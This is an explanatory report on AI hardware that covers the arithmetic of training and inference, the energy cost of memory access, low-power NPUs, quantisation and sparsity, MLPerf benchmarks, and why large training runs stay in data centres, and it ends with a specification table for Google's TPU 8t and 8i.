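# Low-power AI chips and training data centres: how AI hardware is dividing, who controls it and where it can be overseen

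## Training, inference and the range of AI hardware

AI hardware is the chips and machines that do the arithmetic for artificial intelligence. The smallest are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that can detect a spoken word using a few thousandths of a watt. The largest are clusters of tens of thousands of processors that draw as much electricity as a small city. The chips in these clusters, called data-centre accelerators, train the largest models and compute most of those models' answers to people's questions. Smaller chips that draw far less power run trained models inside phones, cars, cameras and industrial machines.

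### What a model computes

A model is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text, sound or an image as a list of numbers and produces another list, such as the probability of each possible next piece of a word or of each object that might be in a photograph. In between, the list passes through a series of layers. To calculate each number in its output, a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products, using a different set of weights for each output number. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the output is 3 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.6. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs does this with a table of about 16.8 million weights. Mathematicians call this matrix multiplication. Layers also include other steps, such as turning negative numbers into zero, but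 these take much less arithmetic.

Training is the computation that sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly. The backward pass is also matrix multiplication, and requires about twice as much of it as the forward pass. Inference is running the finished model to get an output, which needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights fixed. Harvard Edge's *Deployment Paradigm Framework*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, adds that training needs large memory and high total throughput, whereas inference usually needs to answer one request quickly.

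OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, illustrates how much arithmetic training takes compared with inference. According to Harvard Edge, its training took the equivalent of a machine running at a thousand trillion operations per second for about 3,640 days, which OpenAI completed in roughly 15 days by using 10,000 processors. That is about 3 × 10²³ operations. Producing one word-piece with the trained model takes about two operations per weight, or 350 billion, so training used as much arithmetic as producing 900 billion word-pieces. If 100 million people each generated 1,000 word-pieces a day, they would reach that total in nine days. For a popular model, inference can therefore become the larger use of hardware fairly quickly.

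### Operations, watts and joules

Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. A training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Chips in devices often work with small whole numbers instead, and their makers quote speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Watts measure how fast a chip uses energy, and a joule is the energy used in one second at one watt. A phone's thin case limits how many watts its chip can use without overheating, and its battery limits how many joules are available.

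Harvard Edge works through an example with ResNet-50, a widely used network that recognises what is in a photograph. According to the chapter, one image takes 4.1 billion operations, which a phone chip rated at 35 TOPS could do in 0.12 milliseconds. The chip must also read the network's 26 megabytes of weights from memory. At 100 gigabytes per second that takes 0.26 milliseconds, so the memory read limits the speed. If the phone draws 4 watts during that time, processing the image uses about a thousandth of a joule.

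Real phones do much worse. The same chapter gives a time of 5 to 20 milliseconds for a run of MobileNet, a lighter network than ResNet-50, which at 4 watts uses 20 to 80 thousandths of a joule. A TOPS rating is a maximum, and performance in ordinary use can be far lower.

The ceiling comes from simple arithmetic. The European chip maker's *ST Neural-ART Accelerator overview* describes a design with up to 2,304 units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Makers count that as two operations, so at a billion cycles per second the design reaches 4.6 TOPS. People who describe models often count the pair as one operation, and the 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 appears to be such a count. Ratings also depend on how many bits each number has and on whether the maker assumes sparsity, meaning that a fixed share of the weights are zero and the chip skips them. AMD,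 Nvidia's main rival in data-centre processors, lists its Instinct MI355X at about 2,500 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers and sparsity.

### Hardware from milliwatts to gigawatts

In the following table, the microcontroller's ratings come from STMicroelectronics, the typical phone's from Harvard Edge, the robot computer's from a data sheet by the chip designer NVIDIA, the accelerator's from AMD, and the 100-megawatt site's from NVIDIA's specifications. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most common kind of data-centre accelerator.

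| Class | Example | Power | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32N6 | about 0.2 W for its AI unit | 0.6 | Recognising sounds and objects |
| Phone | Flagship smartphone | 2–5 W | about 35 (8-bit) | Photographs, speech, short text tasks |
| Laptop, car or robot computer | Jetson T5000 | 40–130 W | 2,070 (4-bit, sparse) | Robots and other machines |
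| Data-centre accelerator | Instinct MI355X | up to 1,400 W | about 20,000 (4-bit, sparse) | Training and running large models |
| Cluster | 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 100 MW | 2 billion (4-bit, sparse) | The same, at scale |

The lowest-power AI hardware uses less power than the STM32N6, a chip that STMicroelectronics' *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications with STM32N6* presents as powerful enough for real-time computer vision. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) sets out an industry method for measuring the energy use of AI systems and reports a detector that runs on 5.64 milliwatts. Such detectors are often active less than 5 percent of the time, so they can average only microwatts.

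There is no comparable measurement for phones. Tschand and colleagues leave them out because radios and sensors draw fluctuating power alongside the AI chip, and plugging a phone into a laboratory supply changes how it operates. The 2 to 5 watts in the table is better understood as a limit on heat. Harvard Edge describes a model that processes 60 video frames a second for the first minute, then drops to 15 as the phone warms up.

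Power per data-centre chip is rising quickly. AMD publishes speeds but no power figure for the MI455X, launched in July 2026 as the successor to 2025's MI355X. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates that the chip draws more than 2 kilowatts, based on a full rack that draws more than 245 kilowatts. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU is rated at 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The 100-megawatt site has 2.5 kilowatts per GPU in total, which leaves so little for networking and cooling that the design presumably keeps the chips below their maximum power.

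A site of that size is a fraction of what a leading AI company uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's total capacity, all of it rented from other companies, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Chip supply is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024.

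"Low-power" describes a chip's total power draw, not its efficiency. At 130 watts, the Jetson T5000 has a peak of about 16 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server, draws about 24 kilowatts, almost 200 times as much, and has a slightly higher peak of about 17 trillion operations per joule. These are peak ratings, and efficiency in real work will differ.

### Where training and inference take place

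An edge device is a phone, laptop, car, camera or other machine that runs AI where people use it, but usage of the term varies. Shishir Patil, a Berkeley researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Bringing AI to the Edge*, includes everything from telecommunications sites in major cities to smartwatches. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for devices with very limited computing power, memory and battery life. Only the broader definition covers the inspection gateways that the rail company Amtrak ordered for its Northeast Corridor. There, 97 cameras photograph trains passing at up to 125 miles per hour, and Nvidia GPUs beside the track check the images for faults. The gateways aren't small, but they count as edge computing because of their location.

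Data centres both train AI models and run them (inference), although a common shorthand leaves running them to edge devices. The consultancy Deloitte forecast that inference would take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023, and that almost all AI computing would still happen in data centres or on high-end servers that companies own. The two-thirds figure is uncertain because Deloitte takes it from a World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, a co-founder of SambaNova, which sells inference chips. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will overtake training in data centres only by 2030. The two forecasts differ on timing, but in both, data centres do a large amount of inference.

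Large language models account for much of this, partly because they need so much memory. According to Reddi's *Generative AI at the Edge*, models with more than 100 billion weights take up over 200 gigabytes, while a flagship phone has 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Models that reason at length before answering also need more compute. Deloitte cites an estimate that they use more than 100 times the compute of a simple request such as summarising an email. Phones and laptops run smaller language models, but most queries to large ones go to a data centre.

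AMD sells the MI355X for training and inference, and NVIDIA rates every Rubin GPU for both, so knowing which chips a building contains does not show whether it is used for training or inference. Google now makes separate chips for each, though both kinds go into data centres. Inference chips can also draw a lot of power. Deloitte mentions one inference product that needs 370 kilowatts per rack, almost three times the power density of the same supplier's training version.

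Devices may well do more inference than data centres if one counts separate runs of a model, but they do far less if one counts operations. Harvard Edge calculates what would happen if a billion voice assistants relied on data centres for everything. Streaming audio continuously from their microphones would take 32 terabytes per second, and answering 20 queries a day from each would occupy about 210,000 GPUs at peak hours. The chapter calls this physically impossible, but that overstates the difficulty of supplying the processors. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 210,000 GPUs would draw about half a gigawatt, a little over a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The constant streaming is the better argument for processing on the device, and it is why assistants listen for their wake word there and send off only the harder requests.

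Other work stays on the device because a distant data centre cannot respond in time. A signal takes at least 36 milliseconds to travel through fibre from California to Virginia and back, so a machine that must react within 10 milliseconds cannot rely on a data centre on the opposite coast. Privacy and cost are also reasons to process data locally. Medical or personal data can stay on the device and, as Patil points out in Communications of the ACM, part of the electricity bill moves from the cloud provider to the phone's owner.

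Devices also do a little training. In federated learning, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe as the usual method, each device adjusts its own copy of a model on local data and sends the new weights to a server. The server combines them and returns the result to every device. Limited memory and battery life keep training on devices far below the scale of GPT-3's training.

Two questions therefore need separate answers for data-centre hardware and for devices. One is who controls the hardware: who designs and makes the chips, who owns them, and who can still change or disable them after the sale. The other is where governments and other outside bodies can exercise oversight. Rules on training can apply to a model before anyone has a finished copy of its weights, but they do little to control what people do with a copy already on a laptop. Rules on data centres could cover training and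 also most use of large language models. Inference in a car or a camera runs on a machine the customer owns, often without involving a data centre.

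## How a low-power AI chip saves energy

Low-power AI chips save energy mainly by moving numbers less. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, which takes energy E = ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Longer wires have more capacitance, so sending a bit farther at the same voltage takes more energy. Main memory typically sits about a centimetre from the processor, roughly 10,000 times the shortest possible distance between memory and arithmetic on one chip (Lee and Bruck, 2026, *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*).

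### The cost of one operation

Engineers usually start from figures for 45-nanometre chips that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014. The chip architect William Dally reproduces them in a keynote talk. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, but reading one from DRAM, the separate chips that form a computer's main memory, takes 640 picojoules.

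The energy gap between arithmetic and memory access has since widened. Lee and Bruck compared Horowitz's figures with those Google published in 2021 for 7-nanometre technology. The energy for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules, while reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM still took about 1,300. One read therefore uses as much energy as about 1,000 multiplications, up from 350. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in data-centre accelerators, reduces the energy per read to 250–450 picojoules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives similar proportions for 16-bit numbers. A floating-point operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading each bit from DRAM takes 5, so fetching one number uses about as much energy as 500 operations.

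### One matrix multiplication, four ways

Multiplying two 64-by-64 tables of 16-bit numbers shows how much a chip can save by reusing numbers. Each of the 4,096 results takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 262,144 of each in total.

*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists the energy used by operations at 45 nanometres, including access to the small memories on a chip. A 16-bit multiplication uses 0.62 picojoules and an addition 0.18. Reading a number uses 0.12 picojoules from a register (a tiny memory next to the arithmetic), 8 from an on-chip memory that holds 4,096 numbers, and 640 from DRAM. That DRAM figure is at the high end of Horowitz's range. The table below applies these figures, assuming that a write uses as much energy as a read and that keeping the running total uses none.

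| Method | Main memory (µJ) | On-chip storage (µJ) | Arithmetic (µJ) | Total (µJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read both numbers from main memory for every multiplication | 338.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 338.4 |
| Copy both tables to on-chip memory once, then read from there | 7.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Also pass each number from one multiplier to the next | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| The same, with inputs and results staying on the chip | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

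The arithmetic is identical in every row. Using on-chip memory cuts the total energy about 28-fold. Passing numbers between multipliers then removes most of the energy used for on-chip storage, and nearly all that remains is used by the single access to main memory. The last row shows why engineers try so hard to fit a small model's weights entirely on the chip.

These savings depend on using each number many times. Here, each number is used in 64 multiplications. But a language model writing for one user uses most of its weights only once per word-piece, so the chip must spend the full energy of a memory read on each one.

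### Grids of multipliers

The third row of the table describes a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each contain a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. In a common version, the chip loads one weight into each unit and leaves it there. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right with each clock tick. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the unit above, and passes the result down. For example, if a column of two units holds weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and receives inputs of 3 and 5, the upper unit multiplies 0.2 by 3 and passes down 0.6. One tick later, the lower unit multiplies 0.4 by 5, adds the resulting 2.0 to the 0.6, and outputs 2.6.

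The Google engineer Norman Jouppi (2025) writes in *Architectures for the AI Era* that engineers proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s and then largely forgot them. Google returned to the idea in late 2013 for its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks. A full systolic array of 256 by 256 units does 65,536 multiplications per tick while taking in only 256 new inputs. According to Jouppi, each number is reused more than 100 times, and overhead energy per operation falls more than tenfold.

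Google's later paper *TPU v4* (2023) compares a 128-by-128 grid, which uses each input 128 times, with the 4-by-4 blocks of Nvidia's A100, which use each input four times. The paper gives this difference as one likely reason that the A100 drew 30 to 90 percent more power, but its measurements could not separate its effect from that of other differences between the chips. In the paper's test of on-chip memory, an increase from 32 to 160 megabytes improved performance per watt by a factor of 1.24. This is much smaller than the 28-fold saving in the example, presumably because 32 megabytes already allowed most of the reuse.

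Large grids waste capacity on small layers. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs fills only a sixteenth of a 256-by-256 grid. Bigger on-chip memories also use more energy per read. In the 2016 energy figures, a read from a memory eight times larger takes 11 picojoules instead of 8. Designers therefore spread many small memories among the multipliers and keep a larger one further away.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

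Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, and computing with them, in fewer bits. The simplest method is to choose a step size and replace each weight with the nearest whole number of steps. If the weights run from −1 to 1, 8 bits allow 127 steps on either side of zero, and a weight of 0.4 becomes 51 steps, or 0.402. With 4 bits there are only 7 steps on either side, so 0.4 becomes 3 steps, or 0.429. The chip multiplies and adds the whole numbers, then converts the total back to the original scale.

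Memory traffic falls in proportion to the number of bits used for each number. In the example above, going from 16 bits to 8 would halve the 7.9 microjoules spent on main memory, and going to 4 bits would halve it again. The energy used for multiplication falls faster, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules, about 15 times as much as an 8-bit one.

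Whole systems gain less. Tschand and colleagues compared results for BERT, a language model from 2018, at two levels of accuracy. Systems could keep 99 percent of the original accuracy using 8-bit whole numbers. Keeping 99.9 percent at first required 16-bit floating-point numbers, and those systems did about half as much work per joule. When new hardware supported 8-bit floating-point numbers, the stricter version rose to about 85 percent of the looser one's efficiency, an improvement of some 70 percent.

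Chips can also skip weights that are zero. Engineers can often set a large share of a network's weights to zero and retrain the rest without losing much accuracy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) describes a chip called EIE for networks that keep only 10 to 30 percent of their weights. EIE stores the remaining weights with short codes for their positions. It ignores inputs that are zero and sends every other input to all its processing units. Each unit multiplies the input by the non-zero weights in its own rows of the weight matrix.

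Some units have more work than others, so each has a queue of waiting inputs. These queues raised the share of time the units were busy from 50 to 90 percent. The position codes take up about 20 percent of the chip's area and power. On a general-purpose processor, looking up positions adds so much overhead that skipping removed weights is worthwhile only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights remain.

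EIE also replaces each weight with a 4-bit code for one of 16 shared values. Together these steps shrank networks about 30-fold, enough for most networks of the time to fit in on-chip memory. Many current accelerators use a simpler, fixed pattern of zeros, such as two in every four weights. This spreads work evenly across the processing units but limits how much of it they can skip.

### Fixed functions

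A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy fetching instructions, decoding them, finding the right numbers and keeping everything in order. On a 28-nanometre chip, adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.063 picojoules. According to Dally, Turakhia and Han, running that addition as an instruction on an ARM A-15, a phone processor of the period, takes more than 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

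Wiring the function permanently into the chip removes this overhead. An extreme case is Darwin, an accelerator that compares gene sequences. One step of the comparison takes 81,000 picojoules on an Intel server processor and 3.1 on Darwin, even though Darwin's technology is three generations older. A single memory access uses 2.8 of the 3.1 picojoules.

AI chips usually stop short of this and keep some programmability. A matrix instruction on Nvidia's V100 performs 128 floating-point operations at once, so the energy used to handle the instruction is spread over all of them. An NPU (neural processing unit), the part of a device's chip built for AI arithmetic, works the same way on a smaller scale.

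*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos, 2025) measured the benefit on a microcontroller that has both an ordinary ARM core and an NPU. For medium and large networks, the NPU was between 7 and more than 125 times faster and used up to 143 times less energy per inference. The largest speedup and the largest energy saving are similar, which suggests that most of the saving comes from finishing sooner. The energy figure excludes what the board uses while idle, so a sensor that spends nearly all its time waiting would save much less on its total battery use.

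### Computing inside memory

A more radical approach is to do the arithmetic where the data is stored, for example by putting small processors inside DRAM chips. UPMEM, a French company that makes such chips, reported that a 64-bit operation took 170 picojoules instead of 3,010, which it presented as a 20-fold gain. A later evaluation of real UPMEM hardware, cited by Lee and Bruck, found that it used 11 to 20 percent less energy on some database operations and 58 percent more on others. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix and has a commercial reason to favour the approach, but their paper still includes the poor results.

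Moving the processor closer to the memory shortens the wires, but reading the memory cells still takes energy. *Accelerating Bandwidth-Bound Deep Learning Inference with Main-Memory Accelerators* (2020) modelled arithmetic units inside main memory and found that memory access still used more power than the arithmetic. *SIMDRAM* (2021) modelled a design that computes with the DRAM cells themselves. It was more efficient than a processor or a GPU on every operation tested, but its efficiency fell for numbers with more bits, so it suits heavily quantised models best. Programmers also lack standard tools for dividing a program between a processor and its memory, which Lee and Bruck list as an open research problem.

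Analogue designs go further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory itself. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. One step therefore does a whole column of multiplications and additions. But conductance varies between cells and drifts over time, which introduces errors, and converting the currents back into digital numbers takes energy and space.

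These chips also have to beat digital ones that keep improving. In 2017 *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* set a target of 100 trillion operations per joule for an analogue accelerator, compared with 2.3 trillion for Google's first TPU. It also predicted that digital chips would improve tenfold within five to ten years. Nvidia's chips now peak at about 17 trillion, roughly seven times the TPU's figure. However, Nvidia's figure is for 4-bit operations and assumes that some of the values are zeros that can be skipped, whereas the TPU's is for 8-bit operations.

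### Event-driven chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells signal. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a short pulse only when the total passes a threshold. Neurons that receive no pulses do almost no work, so the chip uses less energy when there is less activity. That suits a microphone in a quiet room or a camera facing an empty corridor. The energy saving shrinks when many neurons are active at once. Most AI models also rely on large, regular matrix multiplications, so developers have to convert them or train new ones for these chips. Common software and hardware offer little help with either.

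Projected energy savings can far exceed what laboratory results show. *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) describes a circuit modelled on dendrites, the branches through which nerve cells receive signals. Based on experimental data, the circuit would need 245 microjoules to find the edges in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with an estimated 354 for Nvidia's 2017 V100 and 94 for its 2022 H100. The paper's headline comparison, more than 10,000 times less energy than an H100, uses a projected 0.0032 microjoules, which would require an improvement of about 77,000 times on the experimental figure.

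### Why TOPS per watt misleads

Makers usually advertise efficiency in TOPS per watt, or trillions of operations per joule. STMicroelectronics rates the NPU in its STM32N6 microcontroller at 3 TOPS per watt, or a third of a picojoule per operation. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching an 8-bit weight from external DRAM would take as much energy as 120 of those operations. A model that fetched every weight from DRAM and used it once would get about 0.05 TOPS per watt, a sixtieth of the rating. The STM32N6 has 4.2 megabytes of on-chip memory, which lets small models avoid fetching weights from DRAM.

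Measurements of larger systems show the same effect. Tschand and colleagues found that a recommendation model used 2.3 times as much energy per item as the image network ResNet, while doing only about 6 percent more multiplications. They attribute the difference to moving data.

Shorter numbers and assumed zeros inflate TOPS per watt just as they do TOPS. The peak figure also requires every multiplier to be busy at every tick. When a small layer fills a sixteenth of a grid, useful work drops to a sixteenth of the peak, but power falls less because idle circuits leak current and the memory and clock keep running.

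An efficiency figure also depends on whether the maker divides by the power of the NPU, the chip or the whole device. Tschand and colleagues say that thermal design power, the heat that a cooling system must be able to remove, often far exceeds what a chip draws in practice, so dividing by it can make a chip look less efficient than it is.

### What the benchmarks measure

MLPerf, a family of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures finished tasks instead of operations. Its MLPerf Tiny suite is for chips that, according to MLCommons, typically run at 10 to 250 megahertz and use less than 50 milliwatts. The five tasks in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* are classifying small images, detecting a person, recognising spoken keywords, detecting faults in toy cars from their sound, and detecting a wake word in continuous audio. Each has a fixed accuracy target, such as 90 percent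 for keywords, so a maker can't use so few bits that the model stops working. Entrants in the "closed" division must also use the same model.

Measuring energy is optional. When it is measured, a host computer has the chip run a number of inferences, and the chip changes the voltage on one pin when it starts and when it finishes. A meter records the energy used between the two signals, and the host divides that energy by the number of inferences. The equipment electrically isolates the chip from the host so that power doesn't reach it through the data cable.

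Sources differ on how much of the device MLPerf Tiny's power meter covers. Tschand and colleagues say the aim is to measure the entire device. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes MLPerf Tiny as metering the processor core on its own channel for at least ten seconds and reporting the median of five runs. That study measured whole boards and warns that its figures are only loosely comparable with MLPerf's.

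The round MLCommons (2025) released in September 2025 had 70 results from four entrants, and only 27 of those results included power measurements. Makers choose whether to enter and which results to advertise. Syntiant (2024), which makes chips for always-on listening, reported 43.8 microjoules and 1.5 milliseconds per keyword inference in an earlier round. That works out to about 29 milliwatts while the chip is working, or an average of 44 microwatts at one inference a second, excluding idle power. In the 2025 round, its NDP120 chip led the new continuous-audio test, and Syntiant (2025) says the chip was busy only about 2 percent of the time.

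General-purpose chips have also become more efficient. STMicroelectronics entered its STM32U3, a microcontroller without an NPU, in the MLPerf Tiny benchmark. The chip runs its transistors at close to the lowest voltage that will switch them. Energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts energy use by three-quarters, but the transistors switch more slowly. Marchetto, in *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results*, reports that the STM32U3 used 2.5 times less energy than the company's STM32U5 and nearly six times less than its STM32L4. Faster chips are often less efficient. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) compared microcontrollers running the same models and found that the fastest used the most energy, while the one with the best performance per watt had a low clock speed and little memory.

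MLPerf Power extends the approach to larger machines. Entrants run a task for at least a minute and report how many items the system processes per joule. For servers, MLCommons counts all the power drawn at the wall socket and does not validate any other power figure. Across 1,841 results, Tschand and colleagues found that tiny systems had become between 79 and more than 1,000 times as efficient since the early rounds, but tiny and edge systems had barely improved over the latest three rounds. Software accounts for some of the progress. On identical data-centre hardware, 18 percent of results improved by more than half from one round to the next, though the hardware's TOPS-per-watt rating would have stayed the same.

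### The price of specialisation

Specialised chips can be out of date before they are finished. Google's first TPU could run models but not train them. By late 2014, while the chip was being manufactured, its designers had realised that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. Jouppi says they built the second version around a more conventional programmable processor and added matrix operations to it.

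An NPU has a similar weakness. When a new kind of model includes a step that the NPU's circuits don't support, the general-purpose processor has to do it. If an NPU is 100 times faster than the processor but a tenth of the work stays on the processor, the whole task runs only about nine times faster. Dally, Turakhia and Han recommend adding specialised instructions to a programmable processor, which they say gives much of the benefit at a fraction of the development cost.

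Sales have to cover that cost. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put it at about $80 million for a specialised chip on leading-edge technology in 2018, or $30 million on an older generation. Spread over 80,000 chips, $80 million adds $1,000 to the cost of each, compared with 80 cents if spread over 100 million. Moving software to a specialised processor costs a further $11 per line of code, according to an estimate by Thompson and Spanuth reported in The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*.

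Thompson and Spanuth argue that for decades these costs were rarely worth paying. General-purpose processors improved by 48 percent a year at their peak, so a specialised chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in under two years. Sales of better processors paid for the next improvement, which attracted more buyers. Once progress slowed to 8 percent a year, the same lead would last nine years. In their model, the slowdown reduces the number of chips needed to justify specialisation from about 1,000,000 to 81,000 for a twofold speed-up, and from 83,000 to 15,000 for a hundredfold speed-up.

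They expect the old cycle to run in reverse. As users with suitable tasks leave for specialised chips, general-purpose processors would lose part of the market that paid for their development and improve even more slowly. Computing would then divide into a fast lane and a slow lane. The fast lane would be for work that a chip can do in parallel, in a predictable order, with few memory reads and low precision. Applications would stay in the slow lane if they would gain little from specialised chips, have too small a market to cover the fixed costs, or belong to users who can't coordinate their demand.

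The spread of NPUs supports the economic part of Thompson and Spanuth's argument. Neural networks meet all the technical conditions, and phones sell in numbers far above the break-even points. But Thompson and Spanuth also expected future specialisation to be narrower, with chips made in small numbers for particular users. NPUs are instead in products from flagship phones to microcontrollers, usually as one block on a chip that also has a general-purpose processor. A phone buyer therefore gets both specialised and general-purpose processing, and the division is more between tasks on the same device than between groups of users.

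Ordinary microcontrollers also seem to have become more efficient, judging by the STM32U3, although its 2.5-fold energy saving is small next to the 143-fold maximum that Fanariotis and colleagues measured for an NPU. Fragmentation is easier to see in software. An NPU saves energy only if the developer has converted the app's model to run on it, and STMicroelectronics and Syntiant each supply their own conversion tools. A developer who wants to use both companies' chips has to convert the model twice.

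## Why large training runs stay in data centres

Chips in phones and sensors save energy by keeping a small model's weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Training makes this much harder because the computer has to store several extra numbers for every weight, along with intermediate results from every example. A large run also needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange their results.

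### What training has to store

The layer from earlier has inputs of 3 and 5, weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and an output of 2.6. If the right output is 3.6, both weights need to rise, and the second should rise more because its input is larger. The usual rule multiplies the error, here 1, by each input, which gives one number for each weight, 3 and 5. Engineers call these numbers the gradient. Adding a hundredth of each number to its weight gives new weights of 0.23 and 0.45 and raises the output to 2.94.

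This calculation needs the inputs 3 and 5 again after the example has passed through all the later layers. Inference can discard most intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep them until the backward pass uses them. A model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers that each receive 8,192 numbers per word-piece. Storing only those numbers, at 16 bits each, takes 1.3 megabytes per word-piece, or 5.2 terabytes for the 4 million word-pieces that might be used in one update of the weights. Engineers often store little more than this and recalculate the rest when they need it, which can increase the arithmetic by as much as a third.

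Each weight also takes up memory throughout the run. In a common set-up, the computer keeps the weight and its gradient as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for small updates. Near 0.4, one widely used 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002, so adding 0.0001 would change nothing. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, keeps two more 32-bit numbers per weight, a running average of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages smooth out the noise between sets of examples.

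The total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per weight, or about 1.1 terabytes for 70 billion weights. Running the same model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### Dividing a run across thousands of chips

Six of Google's newest training chips, with 216 gigabytes of memory each, could hold those 1.1 terabytes. Developers use thousands because training requires so many operations. Each word-piece takes about six operations per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion word-pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations per second would need 200 years to do this, while ten thousand of them would need about a week if they lost no time.

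Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the examples. The groups then average their gradients so every copy makes the same update. Model parallelism splits the model across chips. One chip can hold the first few layers and pass its results to a chip that holds the next few. Several chips can also each hold part of every layer's weights and exchange results within each layer. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

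These exchanges limit how many chips can usefully share a run. Suppose eight chips hold each copy of the 70-billion-weight model and each update uses 4 million word-pieces. At the speed above, 1,000 chips finish the arithmetic for one update in 1.7 seconds, and 10,000 chips in 0.17 seconds. But each copy must send 140 gigabytes of gradients, however many copies there are.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a Google network that connects 134,000 training chips with a capacity of 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second for each chip. At that rate, eight chips need 0.4 seconds to send their gradients. With 1,000 chips, the exchange can happen during the arithmetic. With 10,000, it takes more than twice as long as the arithmetic, so the chips sit idle. Using more examples per update would give each chip more work between exchanges, but beyond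 a certain point extra examples barely improve the update.

Links within a smaller group of chips are much faster. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a speed of 19.2 terabits per second for Google's new inference chip, at which the same exchange would take less than a hundredth of a second. Developers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside such groups and use the slower network for the rest.

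Faster networks raise the limit but do not remove it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 65,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. In larger runs, moving data within and between chips would take up most of the time.

Chips that update together wait for each other, so one fault can hold up the whole run. According to Vahdat, Google aims for its training systems to spend more than 97 percent of their time on productive work. To achieve this, the systems monitor tens of thousands of chips and route data around broken links without interrupting the run.

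### Separate chips for training and inference

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026. It is the first generation with one version designed for training and another for inference. The table gives the main specifications of both versions, as published by Gupta and Mugazambi and by Vahdat. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can read from its main memory.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
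|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training large models from scratch | Inference, especially long reasoning |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak speed (trillion 4-bit operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Chips in one tightly linked system | Up to 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |

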